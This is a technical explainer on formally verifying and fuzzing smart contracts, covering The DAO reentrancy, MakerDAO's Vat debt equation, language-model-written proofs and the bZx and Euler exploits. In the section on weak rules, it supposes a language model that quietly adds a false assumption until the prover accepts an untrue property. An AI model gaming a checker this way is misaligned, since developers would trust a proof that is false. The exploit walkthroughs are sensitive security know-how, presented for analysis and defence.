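Bhargavan and colleagues wanted proofs, so they wrote two translators, one for Solidity and one for bytecode, that turn a contract into a program in F*, a language designed for verification. An F* programmer can state what a function may do, and the compiler rejects the program unless an SMT solver can prove the statement. The team used this to require that, if a payment fails, the function either revert or leave the stored data as it was.

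The rule catches contracts that ignore failed payments, but it does not exclude reentrancy, as Bhargavan and colleagues say. Every payment to Carol's contract succeeds, so the theft never breaks the rule. To exclude the theft, somebody would have to write down the contract's invariant and prove by hand that it holds before and after each outside call. The translator, still at an early stage, did not support loops and could handle only 46 of the 396 contracts with published source that Bhargavan and colleagues had collected. At the time, the explorer Etherscan listed 112,802 contracts.

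### A definition of the machine

A proof about bytecode requires an exact definition of the machine that runs it. Hirai, who worked at the Ethereum Foundation, provided one in 2017 in *Defining the Ethereum Virtual Machine for Interactive Theorem Provers*. An interactive theorem prover is a program that checks every step of a proof while a person guides it. The definition is about 2,000 lines long. Hirai tested it against more than 40,000 test cases that all versions of the Ethereum software must pass. The work exposed mistakes in the EVM's written specification.

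The definition covers one contract at a time, so it needs an assumption about what happens during a call to another contract. Hirai's default is the most pessimistic one, that the caller's storage and balance may change in any way. The person writing the proof can instead assume that the contract's invariant survives the call, but then has to prove that the contract preserves it.

Applying this to the fund would have exposed the flaw. A nested call can preserve the invariant only if the invariant is true when that call begins. At line 6 the rows add up to 400, but the fund holds only 300 because it has just paid out 100, so the invariant is false and the proof fails. If line 8 is moved up, the rows add up to 300 when Carol's code starts running, and the proof succeeds.

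Hirai proved a similar theorem about a contract of 501 instructions. It states that a call cannot reduce the contract's balance or change its storage unless the caller's address is the one stored in a particular place. The proof was slow because the prover took 15 seconds for a single instruction of realistic code and the number of cases grew rapidly. Later definitions of the EVM, such as KEVM, also cover calls between contracts.

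### Excluding harmful callbacks in general

Many callbacks are harmless, and some contracts need them. Abraham and colleagues looked for a property that distinguishes the harmful ones without referring to balances or depositors. They call an execution effectively callback free if an execution without callbacks could take the contract from the same starting state to the same final state. A contract is effectively callback free if all its possible executions are.

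Carol's theft fails this test. It leaves the fund empty while other people's rows still total 300 ether. No series of withdrawals made one after another could produce that result, because the first would set Carol's row to zero. In the repaired contract, a nested call changes nothing because Carol's row is already zero, and the result is the same if she makes the second call after the first has finished.

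The property also makes other proofs easier. Abraham and colleagues wrote a simplified DAO in Dafny, a language with a built-in prover, and tried to prove that the rows add up to the balance. When they allowed an outside call to change anything in the contract, the prover failed even on the repaired version. The prover succeeded when they assumed the contract was effectively callback free, because an outside call could no longer affect the rows. Under the same assumption, the short proof for WETH, which takes the calls one after another, is sound.

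No program can decide for every contract whether it has the property, but checking a single execution takes little computation. Abraham and colleagues built a monitor that records which stored values each part of a call reads and writes, then tries to move the nested call before or after the outer one. In the theft, the nested call can't move before the outer call because it lowers the balance that the outer call has already read, and it can't move after because it reads the row that the outer call later sets to zero.

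They ran the monitor on Ethereum's history up to June 2017, about 96 million executions. It flagged 3,321, of which 3,296 were in The DAO, with calls nested up to 146 levels deep. Only about ten of the flagged executions were legitimate, and these came from contracts that used a stored value as a lock against callbacks. The monitor slowed processing by about 3.4%. If every computer on the network had run it and rejected the executions it flagged, the theft would have failed, but this too would have required a change to Ethereum's rules.

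### What a check before launch could have found

These tools came too late for The DAO. Bhargavan et al. and Luu et al. published in October 2016, and Hirai, who had begun in 2015, was still testing how the definition handled calls in 2017. Oyente would probably have made the most difference, since it needed no specification and took about six minutes per contract on average. Luu et al.'s sample of contracts dates from May 5, 2016, when The DAO was still selling tokens. A warning that week could have kept buyers away, but it would have been one of 340 warnings, and somebody would have had to check which were real. An attacker could have run the same scan but would still have had to write the exploit. Agents such as A1 now do both.

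An attempted proof using Hirai's definition or Dafny would have failed at the payment, pointing the programmers to the flaw. But the proof would have been much more work than the simplified examples suggest, because the real contract also had to handle votes and create child DAOs. Proving the contract effectively callback free would have ruled out the theft without anyone having to find the right invariant.

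None of these methods could have shown that The DAO was a safe place for money, because the fund's holders also needed to know that nobody could profit by manipulating the votes. Hirai lists properties of this kind among those people want to prove about contracts, such as that honest bidding is the best strategy in an auction. These properties depend on what the participants know and want, so a contract can handle every callback correctly and still lack them.

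## MakerDAO's debt equation, checked by provers and fuzzers

DAI is a token that its issuer, MakerDAO, tries to keep at one dollar. Users borrow DAI against collateral, as in the lending protocol described earlier, except that the contracts create the DAI for each loan instead of taking it from other users. Barry and Kirstein's *When Invariants Aren't* puts the supply in May 2022 at roughly $6.5 billion, backed by about $10 billion of collateral.

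A contract called the Vat keeps the accounts. Every DAI should match a debt, owed either by a borrower or by MakerDAO itself, which takes over debts when it liquidates loans. So this equation should always hold:

recorded debt = unbacked debt + the sum of (units × rate) over all types of collateral

The recorded debt is a running total of all DAI in existence, and the unbacked debt is MakerDAO's own. The last term is what borrowers owe, and it has this form because of interest. Looping over every loan to add interest would take too much gas, so the Vat records each loan in units and keeps one rate per type of collateral, the current value of a unit in DAI. At 5% interest a year, the rate after two years is 1.05² = 1.1025, and somebody who then borrows 110.25 DAI owes 100 units. When the rate rises, every debt against that collateral rises with it.

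The official documentation for MakerDAO's Vat contract presents the debt equation as a fact. MakerDAO's developers had relied on the equation since 2018 and thought it was mathematically provable. In 2022 they tried to prove it with a tool from Kirstein's company, Certora, and the tool found a counterexample.

### A sequence of permitted calls

The Vat's `init` function sets up a new type of collateral by changing its rate from 0 to 1, and reverts if the rate is not 0. `frob` lets a borrower take out or repay a loan. `fold` raises or lowers a rate, and creates or destroys the corresponding amount of DAI at an address the caller chooses. Suppose there is no unbacked debt and only one type of collateral.

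| Call | Rate | Units owed | Recorded debt | Units × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `init` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `frob`: somebody borrows 100 DAI | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| `fold` lowers the rate by 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| `init` again | 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The call to `fold` makes the loan worthless and destroys 100 DAI, so the equation still holds, with zero on both sides. But the contract now looks as if nobody had set up this type of collateral, so `init` accepts a second call. After that call, the borrower owes 100 DAI again, but the DAI to repay it no longer exists. Barry and Kirstein write that on a large scale, this could push the price of DAI above a dollar and make it hard for borrowers to repay.

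An outsider could not have done this, because only MakerDAO's governance, in which holders of the MKR token vote, and the contracts it has authorised can call `fold` and `init`. They could do far more damage in other ways. MakerDAO warns in its documentation that any authorised contract can steal all the collateral. Governance decisions take effect only after a delay, which gives users time to leave. Nobody lost money. An automated attacker could have found the sequence but not used it, and an agent like A1, which counts only profitable exploits, would have discarded it.

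MakerDAO checked the Vat with internal reviews, tests, fuzzing, outside audits, a bug bounty and formal proofs. The *k dss* repository contains specifications of the Vat's functions for a prover that works on the bytecode. The specification for `heal`, which cancels DAI against unbacked debt, requires the function to subtract the same amount from four stored values. A similar specification for `init` would require it to change a rate from 0 to 1, which it does. One can prove every function correct in this sense without noticing that together they break the equation.

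One repair would be to have `init` check that nobody owes any units of the collateral. Barry and Kirstein announced a fix for future deployments on other blockchains.

### Turning the equation into a question for a solver

To use the Certora Prover, somebody first writes the equation as a rule. In Certora's specification language it takes one line:

```
debt() == vice() + sumOfVaultDebtGhost()
```

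Here `vice` is the unbacked debt. The last term is the total that borrowers owe. No function of the Vat returns this total, so Barry and Kirstein defined a "ghost", a variable that exists only in the specification. The ghost starts at zero. Whenever the contract writes a new rate or a new number of units, the specification adds the change in their product to the ghost.

The prover then translates the contract's bytecode into logic, turning each instruction into a constraint that relates the values before it to the values after it, with symbols in place of numbers. For each function, the prover assumes that the equation holds before the call and uses an SMT solver to check whether any inputs and stored values would make it false afterwards. If such values exist, the solver returns them as a counterexample; otherwise, the function preserves the equation.

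For the three functions above, the question comes down to comparing two changes. None of them affects the unbacked debt.

| Function | Change in recorded debt | Change in units × rate | Can the changes differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `frob`, borrowing d units at rate r | d × r | d × r | No |
| `fold`, raising the rate by x when borrowers owe A units | A × x | A × x | No |
| `init`, when borrowers owe A units | 0 | A | Yes, if A is not 0 |

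The prover's counterexample for `init` began with the recorded debt, the unbacked debt, the ghost variable and the rate all at zero, but with some units owed.

As in the proof for WETH, checking single calls is enough because of induction. If the equation holds at deployment and every function preserves it, it holds after any number of calls. This avoids having to check each sequence of calls separately. The Vat has 16 functions that can change its data, so there are about a trillion possible sequences of ten calls, even before choosing the inputs.

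However, the prover may start from a state that the contract can never reach, because it assumes only that the equation holds there. Barry and Kirstein had to work out for themselves whether a rate could be zero while borrowers owed units, and MakerDAO's engineers knew the Vat well enough to see that `fold` could cause this. If it had been impossible, the counterexample would have been a false alarm. Proving another invariant that excludes the impossible state, and then using it as an assumption, removes such a false alarm.

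This rule treats the recorded debt as the sum of all DAI balances and the stored number of units as the sum over all loans. Barry and Kirstein point out that a full proof would have to show that these running totals are correct, so proving the rule alone would not have been enough.

### Where provers approximate

The Vat is easier to verify than most contracts of its importance because it doesn't depend on any other contract. When a function calls outside code, the user can give the prover a description of what that code may do, called a summary, but the proof is then only as reliable as the summary. Without a summary, the prover has to assume the outside code could do almost anything, which leads to false alarms.

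Loops are a problem because a solver can't follow an unknown number of repetitions. Trail of Bits' *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* (2024) explains that the Certora Prover may copy the body of a loop a fixed number of times and report any further repetition as a violation. The user then has to find a limit that covers all real cases or describe the loop's effect another way. The ghost in the debt equation takes the second approach by keeping a running total instead of looping over collateral types.

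Solvers are fast at sums of unknowns but slow at products of two unknowns, such as units × rate. No algorithm can solve all problems with such products for whole numbers of any size. EVM numbers are limited to 256 bits, so a solver could in principle try every pair, but there are 2⁵¹² pairs. Solvers instead use shortcuts that work for only some formulas. If a solver runs out of time, the user has neither a proof nor a counterexample.

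The Certora Prover is designed so that its approximations cause false alarms, not false proofs. Barry and Kirstein write that, apart from bugs in the prover itself, it should never miss a violation. *Neuroforger* (Bartoletti and Lipparini, 2026) describes a case where it did. The example is a small contract called Bank, which takes deposits and pays withdrawals as WETH does, and the property is that a withdrawal never changes anybody else's row. Reentrancy makes this property false, because a contract that withdraws ether can immediately send it to a second contract, which deposits it again and so changes its own row during the withdrawal.

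The Certora Prover reported that the property held, although it is false. SolCMC, the model checker that comes with the Solidity compiler, returned "unknown" with the Z3 solver and "false" with the Eldarica solver, but Eldarica gave no counterexample. The violation is harmless because the new deposit is backed by real ether. But a proof tool that accepts a false property of a 28-line contract could also miss a harmful violation.

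Writing specifications and getting them proved can also take a long time. For *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity*, Bartoletti, Lipparini and Pompianu (2025) translated a large set of properties for both tools. The Certora Prover often rejected true properties at first, for example because it included cases where a contract calls itself, even though the code never does this. They had to add assumptions and extra invariants before the proofs succeeded. Veridise's *Find out why MakerDAO chose us for crypto security* reports that three people spent a combined 14 months of work verifying a version of the Vat for StarkNet, another blockchain network.

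### What each tool relies on

The main tools differ in what they examine and in how much of the contract's behaviour a successful check covers.

| Tool | What it examines | Method | Sequences covered | What the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certora Prover | Bytecode | Induction, with one solver query or more per function | Any length | The translation into logic, the summaries, the treatment of loops, the solvers |
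| SMTChecker, which contains SolCMC | Solidity source | A solver that searches for the necessary invariants itself | Any length, if the solver finishes | The translation into logic, the solver, the compiler |
| KEVM and Kontrol | Bytecode | Symbolic execution with a definition of the EVM in a language called K | Whatever the stated claim covers | The definition, K's prover, the solver |
| hevm and Halmos | Bytecode | Symbolic execution of tests | Usually up to a chosen number of calls | The tool's own version of the EVM, the solver |
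| EVM models in Lean, Isabelle or Dafny | Usually bytecode | Theorems about the model | Whatever the theorem covers | The model and the proof checker |

The SMTChecker is the most convenient, since developers write the property as an assertion in the contract and run the compiler. It can express only properties that hold in every reachable state, not rules that compare two different moments. It also examines the source code, so it would miss errors that the compiler introduces. Certora (2022) says its prover works on bytecode, which avoids this problem.

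KEVM is a complete definition of the EVM that can run contracts and serve as the basis for proofs. Kontrol applies it to tests that developers write for Foundry, a popular Solidity toolkit. Halmos also accepts Foundry tests. Developers therefore don't have to learn a new specification language, but the test has to set up the contract in a sensible state, and the result holds only for that set-up.

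With a model in Lean or Isabelle, as in Hirai's early work, the user has to trust the least software. A small program checks every step of the proof, so a mistake in the software that searches for proofs can't get a false theorem accepted. Dafny's users also have to trust its SMT solver. All three depend on the model behaving like the real EVM, which its developers can test but not prove, because the software that runs Ethereum is not a mathematical object. Guiding the proof also takes a lot of work, though AI models increasingly do it.

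None of these tools protects against a wrong property. Certora states in its reports that the prover doesn't check cases the specification leaves out.

### Trying every input, up to a number of calls

Halmos, from the investment firm a16z, starts from a real initial state and executes sequences of calls with unknown inputs. It therefore can't start from an impossible state, but it covers only sequences up to a chosen length.

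Halmos's developers have often demonstrated it on MiniVat, a simplified Vat with four functions, one type of collateral and no restrictions on who may call them. *Pro tip*, by Viggiano, reports that Halmos found a violation of the debt equation in 12 seconds. *Modern invariant testing with halmos*, by Karmacoma and Park, reports 2.8 seconds with a newer version.

The counterexample that Karmacoma and Park printed, a call to `frob` followed by a call to `init`, differs from the one MakerDAO found. In their test, MiniVat starts with a rate of zero and allows borrowing at that rate. Borrowers get no DAI for the units they owe, and `init` then gives those units a value. The real Vat doesn't allow borrowing until `init` has set a rate, so this flaw comes from the simplification.

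MiniVat also shows a limit of bounded proofs. If the test calls `init` once during set-up, no two further calls can break the equation, but three can: `frob`, `fold` and `init`. Halmos, limited to two calls, would report success. Its proof would be valid for every amount a caller could choose, but it would miss the flaw because exposing it takes a third call.

Karmacoma and Park also ran Halmos on the full Vat. With a limit of two calls and any possible sender, it reported a violation after three minutes. The test was at fault, because it adds up what borrowers owe for only one type of collateral, "gems", while the counterexample uses a different type with the identifier 0. Judging by the inputs, an authorised caller first uses the liquidation function, `grab`, to add units to type 0, whose rate is still zero. The caller then uses `fold` to raise the rate to the smallest value above zero,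 which creates DAI. The test counts this DAI in the recorded debt but omits the matching units from its sum. The equation still holds when the sum includes type 0.

The first of these calls does give another way to break the real equation. Calling `init` after `grab` gives the units value although nobody has received any DAI for them. Barry and Kirstein had "high confidence" that `fold` offered the only way, because a borrower can't take out a loan at a rate of zero, but `grab` can add units without that check. Only authorised callers can use `grab`, so outsiders can't break the equation this way, and the repair suggested above would also block it. This is a small example of why it helps to search for remaining counterexamples with a tool after explaining the first one.

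With at most two calls, Halmos followed 70 paths for MiniVat and 1,091 for the full Vat. Each further call multiplies the number of paths, so the computation needed grows quickly as the limit is raised. Viggiano mentions earlier research in which some invariants broke only after as many as ten transactions. Induction is more promising for such invariants, even if it takes more work to exclude impossible states.

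### Fuzzing the same equation

Most fuzzers for smart contracts keep call sequences that reached new parts of the code and change them slightly. They also try numbers that appear in the program. This matters for the debt equation because only one of 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs to `fold` brings a rate to exactly zero, so random guessing would almost never find it. The contract stores a rate of 1 as 10²⁷, and a fuzzer can find this number in the code.

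Trail of Bits, which makes the fuzzers Echidna and Medusa, wrote the debt equation as a short Solidity function and ran Echidna on it. Echidna found a violation in less than a minute on an ordinary laptop. The repository *fuzz vs fv* contains the test, so anyone can repeat it.

Trail of Bits did the same with a flaw that Certora's prover had found in Compound, a lending protocol. Compound used 16 bits to record which assets a borrower had deposited, but the code read only eight of them, so it could overlook part of the borrower's collateral and allow a liquidation that should have been impossible. Echidna found a violation within minutes. Trail of Bits concludes that fuzzers find the same bugs as provers but require much less skill and time, and that writing good invariants is 80% of the work.

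The evidence supports the point about invariants better than the comparison between fuzzers and provers. MakerDAO had used fuzzers for years without finding the flaw, so probably nobody had run one on this equation with permission to call `init` and `fold`. Once somebody had written the rule and the set-up, either kind of tool could find the flaw. But Trail of Bits knew both flaws in advance, which makes it much easier to write a test that exposes them. Two cases also can't show how often fuzzers miss what provers find. Both companies have a commercial interest in the comparison, since Trail of Bits sells fuzzing services and Certora sells formal verification.

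Another MakerDAO bug, in the governance voting contract DSChief, is very hard to find with random inputs. In a forum post, *Using automatic analysis tools with MakerDAO contracts*, one of Echidna's developers explains that every sequence that triggers the bug includes a call with one particular hash. The hash looks random but is computed from other data by a fixed calculation. A fuzzer has practically no chance of guessing it unless somebody writes the test to compute it.

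Consensys Diligence's *Benchmarking Smart-Contract Fuzzers* (2023) notes that nobody can know in advance which fuzzer will do best on a given contract. *Olympia* (Chadt, Hochrainer and colleagues, 2024) compared four fuzzers on 200 artificial contracts, each built as a maze with a bug at the exit. To take a step through the maze, a fuzzer has to find an input that meets the conditions in the code. Each fuzzer had an hour per contract.

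| Fuzzer | Bugs found in 200 contracts | Longest successful search |
|---|---|---|
| ItyFuzz | 147 | 3.7 minutes |
| Echidna | 83 | 58.3 minutes |
| Medusa | 58 | 59.2 minutes |
| Foundry | 31 | 20 minutes |

The number of misses is more informative than the order, which may be different for real contracts because they are not mazes. Every contract had a bug, yet Foundry's fuzzer found nothing in 169 of them after an hour on each. Running a fuzzer for longer doesn't always help. ItyFuzz found each of its bugs in under four minutes, but found nothing in the other 53 contracts after a full hour on each.

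If a fuzzer tries n independent random sequences and none breaks a property, a developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of such sequences would break it. Trail of Bits' *Curvance* (2024) reports using between 10 million and 100 billion iterations in a nine-week audit of the lending protocol Curvance. A hundred billion clean runs would indicate that violations are extremely rare among random sequences. This is good evidence that ordinary use won't break the contract by accident, but much weaker evidence against theft, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. If an attacker can work out the triggering value from the code, a flaw that occurs at one value in 2²⁵⁶ is as useful to them as one that occurs at half of all values.

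A bounded proof has no such gap within its limits, and an inductive proof covers any number of calls. But fuzzing is fast, and it runs the actual bytecode, so a violation it finds is real as long as the set-up is realistic, and there are no false alarms from approximations to sort out. It makes sense to start with a fuzzer, fix what it finds, and then try to prove the properties that matter most.

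### Counterexamples and proofs written by language models

Language models now write counterexamples, proofs and specifications. A computer can check a counterexample by running it and a proof by going through its steps, but it has no comparable way to check that a specification expresses what the developers want.

The simplest method is to ask a language model whether a property holds. Bartoletti and colleagues did this with five kinds of contract, from the 28-line Bank to a simplified version of the lending protocol Aave. They made many slightly different versions of each contract, some of which broke a property, and described the properties in plain English. GPT-5 was right in about 92% of cases and GPT-4 in about 70%. GPT-5 also did better than SolCMC and the Certora Prover on the properties each tool can express. It could also handle some properties that neither tool can express, such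 as whether some sequence of transactions can remove all the ether from a contract.

A model's answers are therefore useful advice, but they can't replace a proof. If a developer asks about 100 properties and eight of the answers are wrong, the developer can't tell from the answers which eight. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the error rate is probably lower now, but the developer still has to take each "true" on trust.

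Neuroforger, a tool that Bartoletti and Lipparini built around GPT-5, solves this problem when the answer is "false". The user writes a Solidity test for a violation of the property, leaving gaps for details such as the attacker's contract, the transactions and the amounts. The model fills the gaps, and Foundry runs the completed test. If the test passes, the property is false, whatever the model's reasoning was. If it fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. When the model finds no counterexample, the tool answers "true?" because the property remains unproven.

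On 109 tasks with versions of the Bank contract, Neuroforger found a working counterexample for 48 of the 52 false properties, usually on the first attempt. It wrongly answered "true?" for the other four and correctly gave that answer for all 57 true properties. Bartoletti and Lipparini excluded one further task because its only counterexample needs 2²⁵⁶ − 1 calls, more than anyone could make.

The test covered only one small contract, and a person had to check that the model had filled the gaps with the right kinds of things. The language also can't express every property. Refuting "depositors can always get their money out", for instance, requires showing that no sequence of actions works, which a single test can't do. Still, the approach suits flaws like MakerDAO's, which A1 and the agents in SCONE-bench would pass over because exploiting them makes no profit. Before a contract goes live,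 Neuroforger can look for violations of any rule the developer can write as a test.

The division of labour is similar for proofs. In leonardoalt's experiment with the stripped-down WETH, Claude wrote the proof and a separate program checked it. Even if the model is unreliable, a wrong proof fails the check. The model's reliability does matter if it also writes the description of the program. In *Towards Automated Formal Verification of zkEVMs Using LLM-Guided Constraint Synthesis* (2026), a tool called VeriSynth has a language model translate source code into constraints for the solver Z3, and sends errors and counterexamples back to the model for repair. The paper warns that a small slip, such as leaving out one branch of the code, can make the translation unsound. The solver would then prove something about a different program.

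### Rules that are too weak

Most developers don't write specifications, so it would help if language models wrote them. PropertyGPT, an early system for this, prompts GPT-4 with relevant examples from past Certora reports to generate new properties for a Solidity program, according to *AutoACSL* (2026). These can be invariants, rules, or conditions that must hold before or after a function runs, according to *A Contemporary Survey of Large Language Model Assisted Program Analysis* (2025). This should work well for properties that many contracts share, such as a token's total supply staying the same after a transfer. Past reports are less useful for properties that depend on one protocol's design, such as the debt equation.

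A model may write a specification that is true but too weak. *VerusEval* (2026), which deals with Rust programs, lists several ways this happens: the specification may omit a necessary condition, exclude inputs that users can supply, or be vacuous, meaning it holds whatever the program does. In each case the program passes verification. Testing the specification on examples with known results can expose such mistakes, but only for the situations the examples cover.

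Some weak rules are easy to detect. A function that always reverts satisfies any rule about what is true after it succeeds, and the Certora Prover warns about this. Developers can also plant a bug in the code and run the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't cover that bug. A language model can also help. When Bartoletti and colleagues gave GPT-5 the properties from two of Certora's audits, it pointed out inconsistencies between the English descriptions and the formal rules.

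A wrong assumption is harder to notice. Suppose a model writes the debt equation as a rule and keeps revising the specification until the prover accepts it. The counterexample for `init` starts with a rate of zero and some units owed. The model could remove it by adding one line telling the prover to assume that nobody owes units of a collateral whose rate is zero. The line would look routine, because Bartoletti and colleagues added assumptions to their own specifications to exclude behaviour that the code made impossible. The prover would then accept the equation, although it is false. Justifying the line requires proving it as a separate invariant, and that proof fails at `fold`, which can lower the rate to zero while borrowers still owe 100 units.

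## Euler, flash loans and rules about economic behaviour

MakerDAO's debt equation is a rule about a contract's own records. A lending protocol can keep correct records and still lose its lenders' money, because its safety also depends on what the collateral is worth and on what its users stand to gain. Attackers exploit this dependence with large sums, which they have been able to borrow through flash loans since 2020.

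### Borrowing without collateral

A flash loan works because transactions are atomic. A bare-bones flash lender needs only one function:

```
1  function flashLoan(uint amount) external {
2    uint owed = token.balanceOf(address(this)) + amount * 9 / 10000;
3    token.transfer(msg.sender, amount);
4    Borrower(msg.sender).useLoan(amount);
5    require(token.balanceOf(address(this)) >= owed);
6  }
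```

Line 3 pays out the tokens. Line 4 runs the borrower's code, which can trade, lend and borrow anywhere on the blockchain before it sends the tokens back. Line 5 checks that they have been returned with a 0.09% fee, the rate that the lending protocol Aave charged in 2020. If they haven't, the transaction reverts, which undoes the loan and everything the borrower did with it. The lender can't lose money to a defaulting borrower, so it has no reason to ask for collateral or limit the amount. Anyone could borrow Aave's whole pool, which held more than $1 billion by September 2020 (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020, *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit*).

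Most flash loans are harmless. Qin and colleagues counted 5,616 from Aave between January and September 2020, used mainly for liquidations and arbitrage (buying a token where it is cheap and selling it where it costs more). One trader borrowed about two million dollar-pegged tokens, traded them through two pools and made a profit of 16,182 tokens.

An attacker with enough money could exploit the same flaws without a flash loan, but flash loans mean that developers can no longer dismiss an attack just because it would take $100 million. A proof that holds for every amount a caller could send already covers flash loans, while a test that gives the simulated attacker a modest balance may not.

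### The bZx thefts

In February 2020, attackers took money twice within four days from bZx, a protocol for lending and for trading with borrowed money. On February 15, the attacker used a flash loan of 10,000 ether and WBTC, a token that tracks the price of bitcoin.

| Step | Ether in the attacker's hands |
|---|---|
| Borrow 10,000 ether from the exchange dYdX | 10,000 |
| Deposit 5,500 in the lending protocol Compound and borrow 112 WBTC | 4,500 |
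| Deposit 1,300 in bZx for a bet against ether | 3,200 |
| Sell the 112 WBTC on Uniswap | 10,071 |
| Repay the flash loan | 71 |

The bet made the other steps profitable. bZx added 4,338 ether of its lenders' money to the attacker's 1,300 and sold all of it for WBTC in a Uniswap pool that held only 2,818 ether. It therefore paid about 110 ether per WBTC, three times the previous price of 36.55. The attacker then sold 112 WBTC into the same pool at the inflated price. Over the next two days they bought back 112 WBTC for 4,378 ether and recovered their 5,500 ether from Compound. In total they made 1,194 ether, about $350,000. The bZx lenders had lent 4,338 ether and were left with 51.35 WBTC, worth 2,007 ether.

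The property that a new position must be worth more than its debt would have excluded this theft. According to Qin and colleagues, bZx's contracts already contained such a check, but the code did not invoke it properly. The check also has to use the right price. Right after bZx's own trade, Uniswap's price was about 329 ether per WBTC, and at that price the ruined position would have looked very safe.

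The February 18 theft exploited this weakness. bZx read the price of sUSD, a dollar token, from two exchanges, Uniswap and Kyber. The attacker took a flash loan of 7,500 ether and spent 900 of it on sUSD there, which pushed the price from 268 sUSD per ether to about 108. The attacker then bought more sUSD for 3,518 ether from Synthetix, where the price had not moved. At the distorted price, this sUSD was enough collateral to borrow 6,799 ether from bZx, although it was really worth about 4,099. The attacker repaid the flash loan, abandoned the collateral and kept 2,381 ether, about $635,000. A solvency check would have passed, because the loan was well covered at the price bZx used.

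Neither attacker chose the best amounts. Qin and colleagues described each step as a function from one state of the contracts to the next, and used a standard optimization program to search for the amounts with the highest profit. In 13 milliseconds, it found amounts that would have raised the profit of the February 18 theft from 2,381 to 6,324 ether. That attack needed more gas than a block allowed at the time, but a version within the limit made 4,167 ether on a copy of the blockchain. The program chose only the amounts, and a person had to supply the sequence of steps. Five years later, two of the same researchers, Gervais and Zhou, built A1, which uses a language model to choose both.

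### How the Euler attacker profited from a donation

Euler, a lending protocol that opened in December 2021, lost about $197 million on March 13, 2023. The attacker made one of their own accounts insolvent, then used another to take over its collateral at a discount, without manipulating any prices.

Three of Euler's features made this possible. The function `mint` let a user create collateral and debt together, as if they had repeatedly borrowed DAI and deposited it. The debt could reach 95% of the collateral when both were in the same token. The discount for liquidators grew as the borrower's position got worse, up to 20%. And `donateToReserves` let a user give collateral to the protocol's reserves without checking that the account was still healthy afterwards. Stephens, who heads the security company Veridise, points out that deposits, withdrawals, transfers and the other functions that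 moved a user's funds all ended with that check.

The attacker began with a flash loan of 30 million DAI. The table tracks the borrowing account. It uses the balances in Cyfrin's *How did the Euler Finance hack happen?*, with collateral converted to DAI at the first deposit's rate. The health score is the maximum the account may borrow divided by what it has borrowed, and anyone can liquidate an account with a score below 1.

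| Step | Collateral (millions) | Debt (millions) | Health score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit 20 million DAI | 20 | 0 | – |
| `mint` | 220 | 200 | 1.04 |
| Repay 10 million | 220 | 190 | 1.09 |
| `mint` again | 420 | 390 | 1.02 |
| `donateToReserves` | 318 | 390 | 0.75 |
| Liquidation by the attacker's other account | 0 | 136 | – |

At a score of 0.75 the discount was at its maximum, so the liquidating account received all 318 million of the collateral but took on only 259 million of the debt. The other 136 million stayed with the empty account, and the attacker had no reason to repay it. The attacker had given away 102 million and escaped 136 million of debt, and the difference was other depositors' money. Cyfrin notes that the liquidation code relied on the assumption that a borrower's collateral could never be worth less than the debt.

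The liquidating account then withdrew all 38.9 million DAI in the pool. The attacker used 30 million to repay the flash loan and kept about 8.9 million as profit. According to BlockSec's *Euler Finance Incident* (2024), the attacker used similar transactions against the pools of five other tokens.

A frontrunning bot took the DAI before the attacker could, according to Euler Finance's *War & Peace* (2024). The attacker deployed the exploit contract at 8:50:23. Twelve seconds later, the bot deployed an exact copy, and 24 seconds after that it used the copy to take $8.8 million. The bot's owner later wrote that this had been an accident. They tried to return the money, but the copied contract could send funds only to the attacker's address, which was written into its code.

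Over the next three weeks, the attacker returned assets worth about $240 million. This exceeded the original loss because the attacker had converted much of the money into ether, which then rose in price. A small part was not recovered, including 100 ether sent to a service that hides the source of funds. The recovery depended on negotiations and on an investigation whose methods Euler Finance has not disclosed.

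### Who had checked the function

Euler's developers had commissioned more reviews than most. Solidified and ZK Labs examined all the main contracts in April and May 2021 and found nothing critical, according to Euler Finance's *Euler smart contracts co-audited by Solidified and ZK Labs*. Halborn reviewed 23 contracts over the following month. Sherlock, which also insured the protocol, delivered the fourth report around the launch. All of these reviews took place before Euler added `donateToReserves` in July 2022.

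Euler Finance's *Audits* also lists Certora as a reviewer. Certora's review was probably before the launch too, since Sherlock's report was already the fourth. A proof about the launch version would not cover a function added later unless somebody ran the prover again on the new code.

The function was part of a fix for an earlier problem. Someone had reported through the bug bounty that an attacker could take the first depositor's money in a new pool, and some existing pools needed larger reserves to prevent this. Sherlock audited the fix with its own insurance money at stake and missed the flaw. It later paid $4.5 million, according to The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023). Omniscia, another auditor, had reviewed only Euler's connection to the Chainlink oracle. The flaw stayed on the blockchain for eight months despite a $1 million bounty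 (CryptoPotato).

The auditors may have overlooked the missing solvency check in `donateToReserves` because an honest user has no reason to give away collateral. Stephens recommends listing every function that can change a balance and confirming that each one checks solvency, however harmless it looks. Veridise's tool does this automatically, and Stephens reports that it flags only `donateToReserves` in the relevant contract. Verma, in *Euler Finance Exploit Analysis*, disagrees, arguing that automated tools can't catch flaws of this kind. Stephens is right that a tool can find the missing check, though it is easier to write a search for a known flaw. Verma's view applies better to the question of profit, because one can't tell from `donateToReserves` alone that creating an unhealthy account is profitable.

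To find the Euler attack, a tool that searches for profit needs the flash loan, two accounts and at least four calls in the right order, but one that searches for violations of a solvency rule can stop at the donation, which breaks the rule. In *euler-hack-poc*, by anajuliabit, a short test of such a rule fails because of the donation function. Today's best agents could probably have found the whole attack, since the code was public and the donation function lacked a check that similar functions had.

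### A healthy account stays healthy

For Euler's second version, Certora proved a property that it called the "Holy Grail". Two of its engineers worked inside the project for six months, according to Euler Finance's *Securing Euler*. Let s be a state of the contracts and a an account. For each type of collateral c, the weight w(c) is the fraction of its value that a user may borrow. One can then write the property in two lines:

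```
healthy(s, a)  means  Σ w(c) × price(c) × amount(s, a, c)  ≥  value of a's debt in s
healthy(s, a)  implies  healthy(f(s, x), a)   for all s, a, functions f and inputs x
```

The rule applies only when prices and interest stay fixed during the call, because a fall in prices can make an account unhealthy without any fault in the code. Certora (2026) attaches a similar condition to the same rule for another lending protocol, Suilend.

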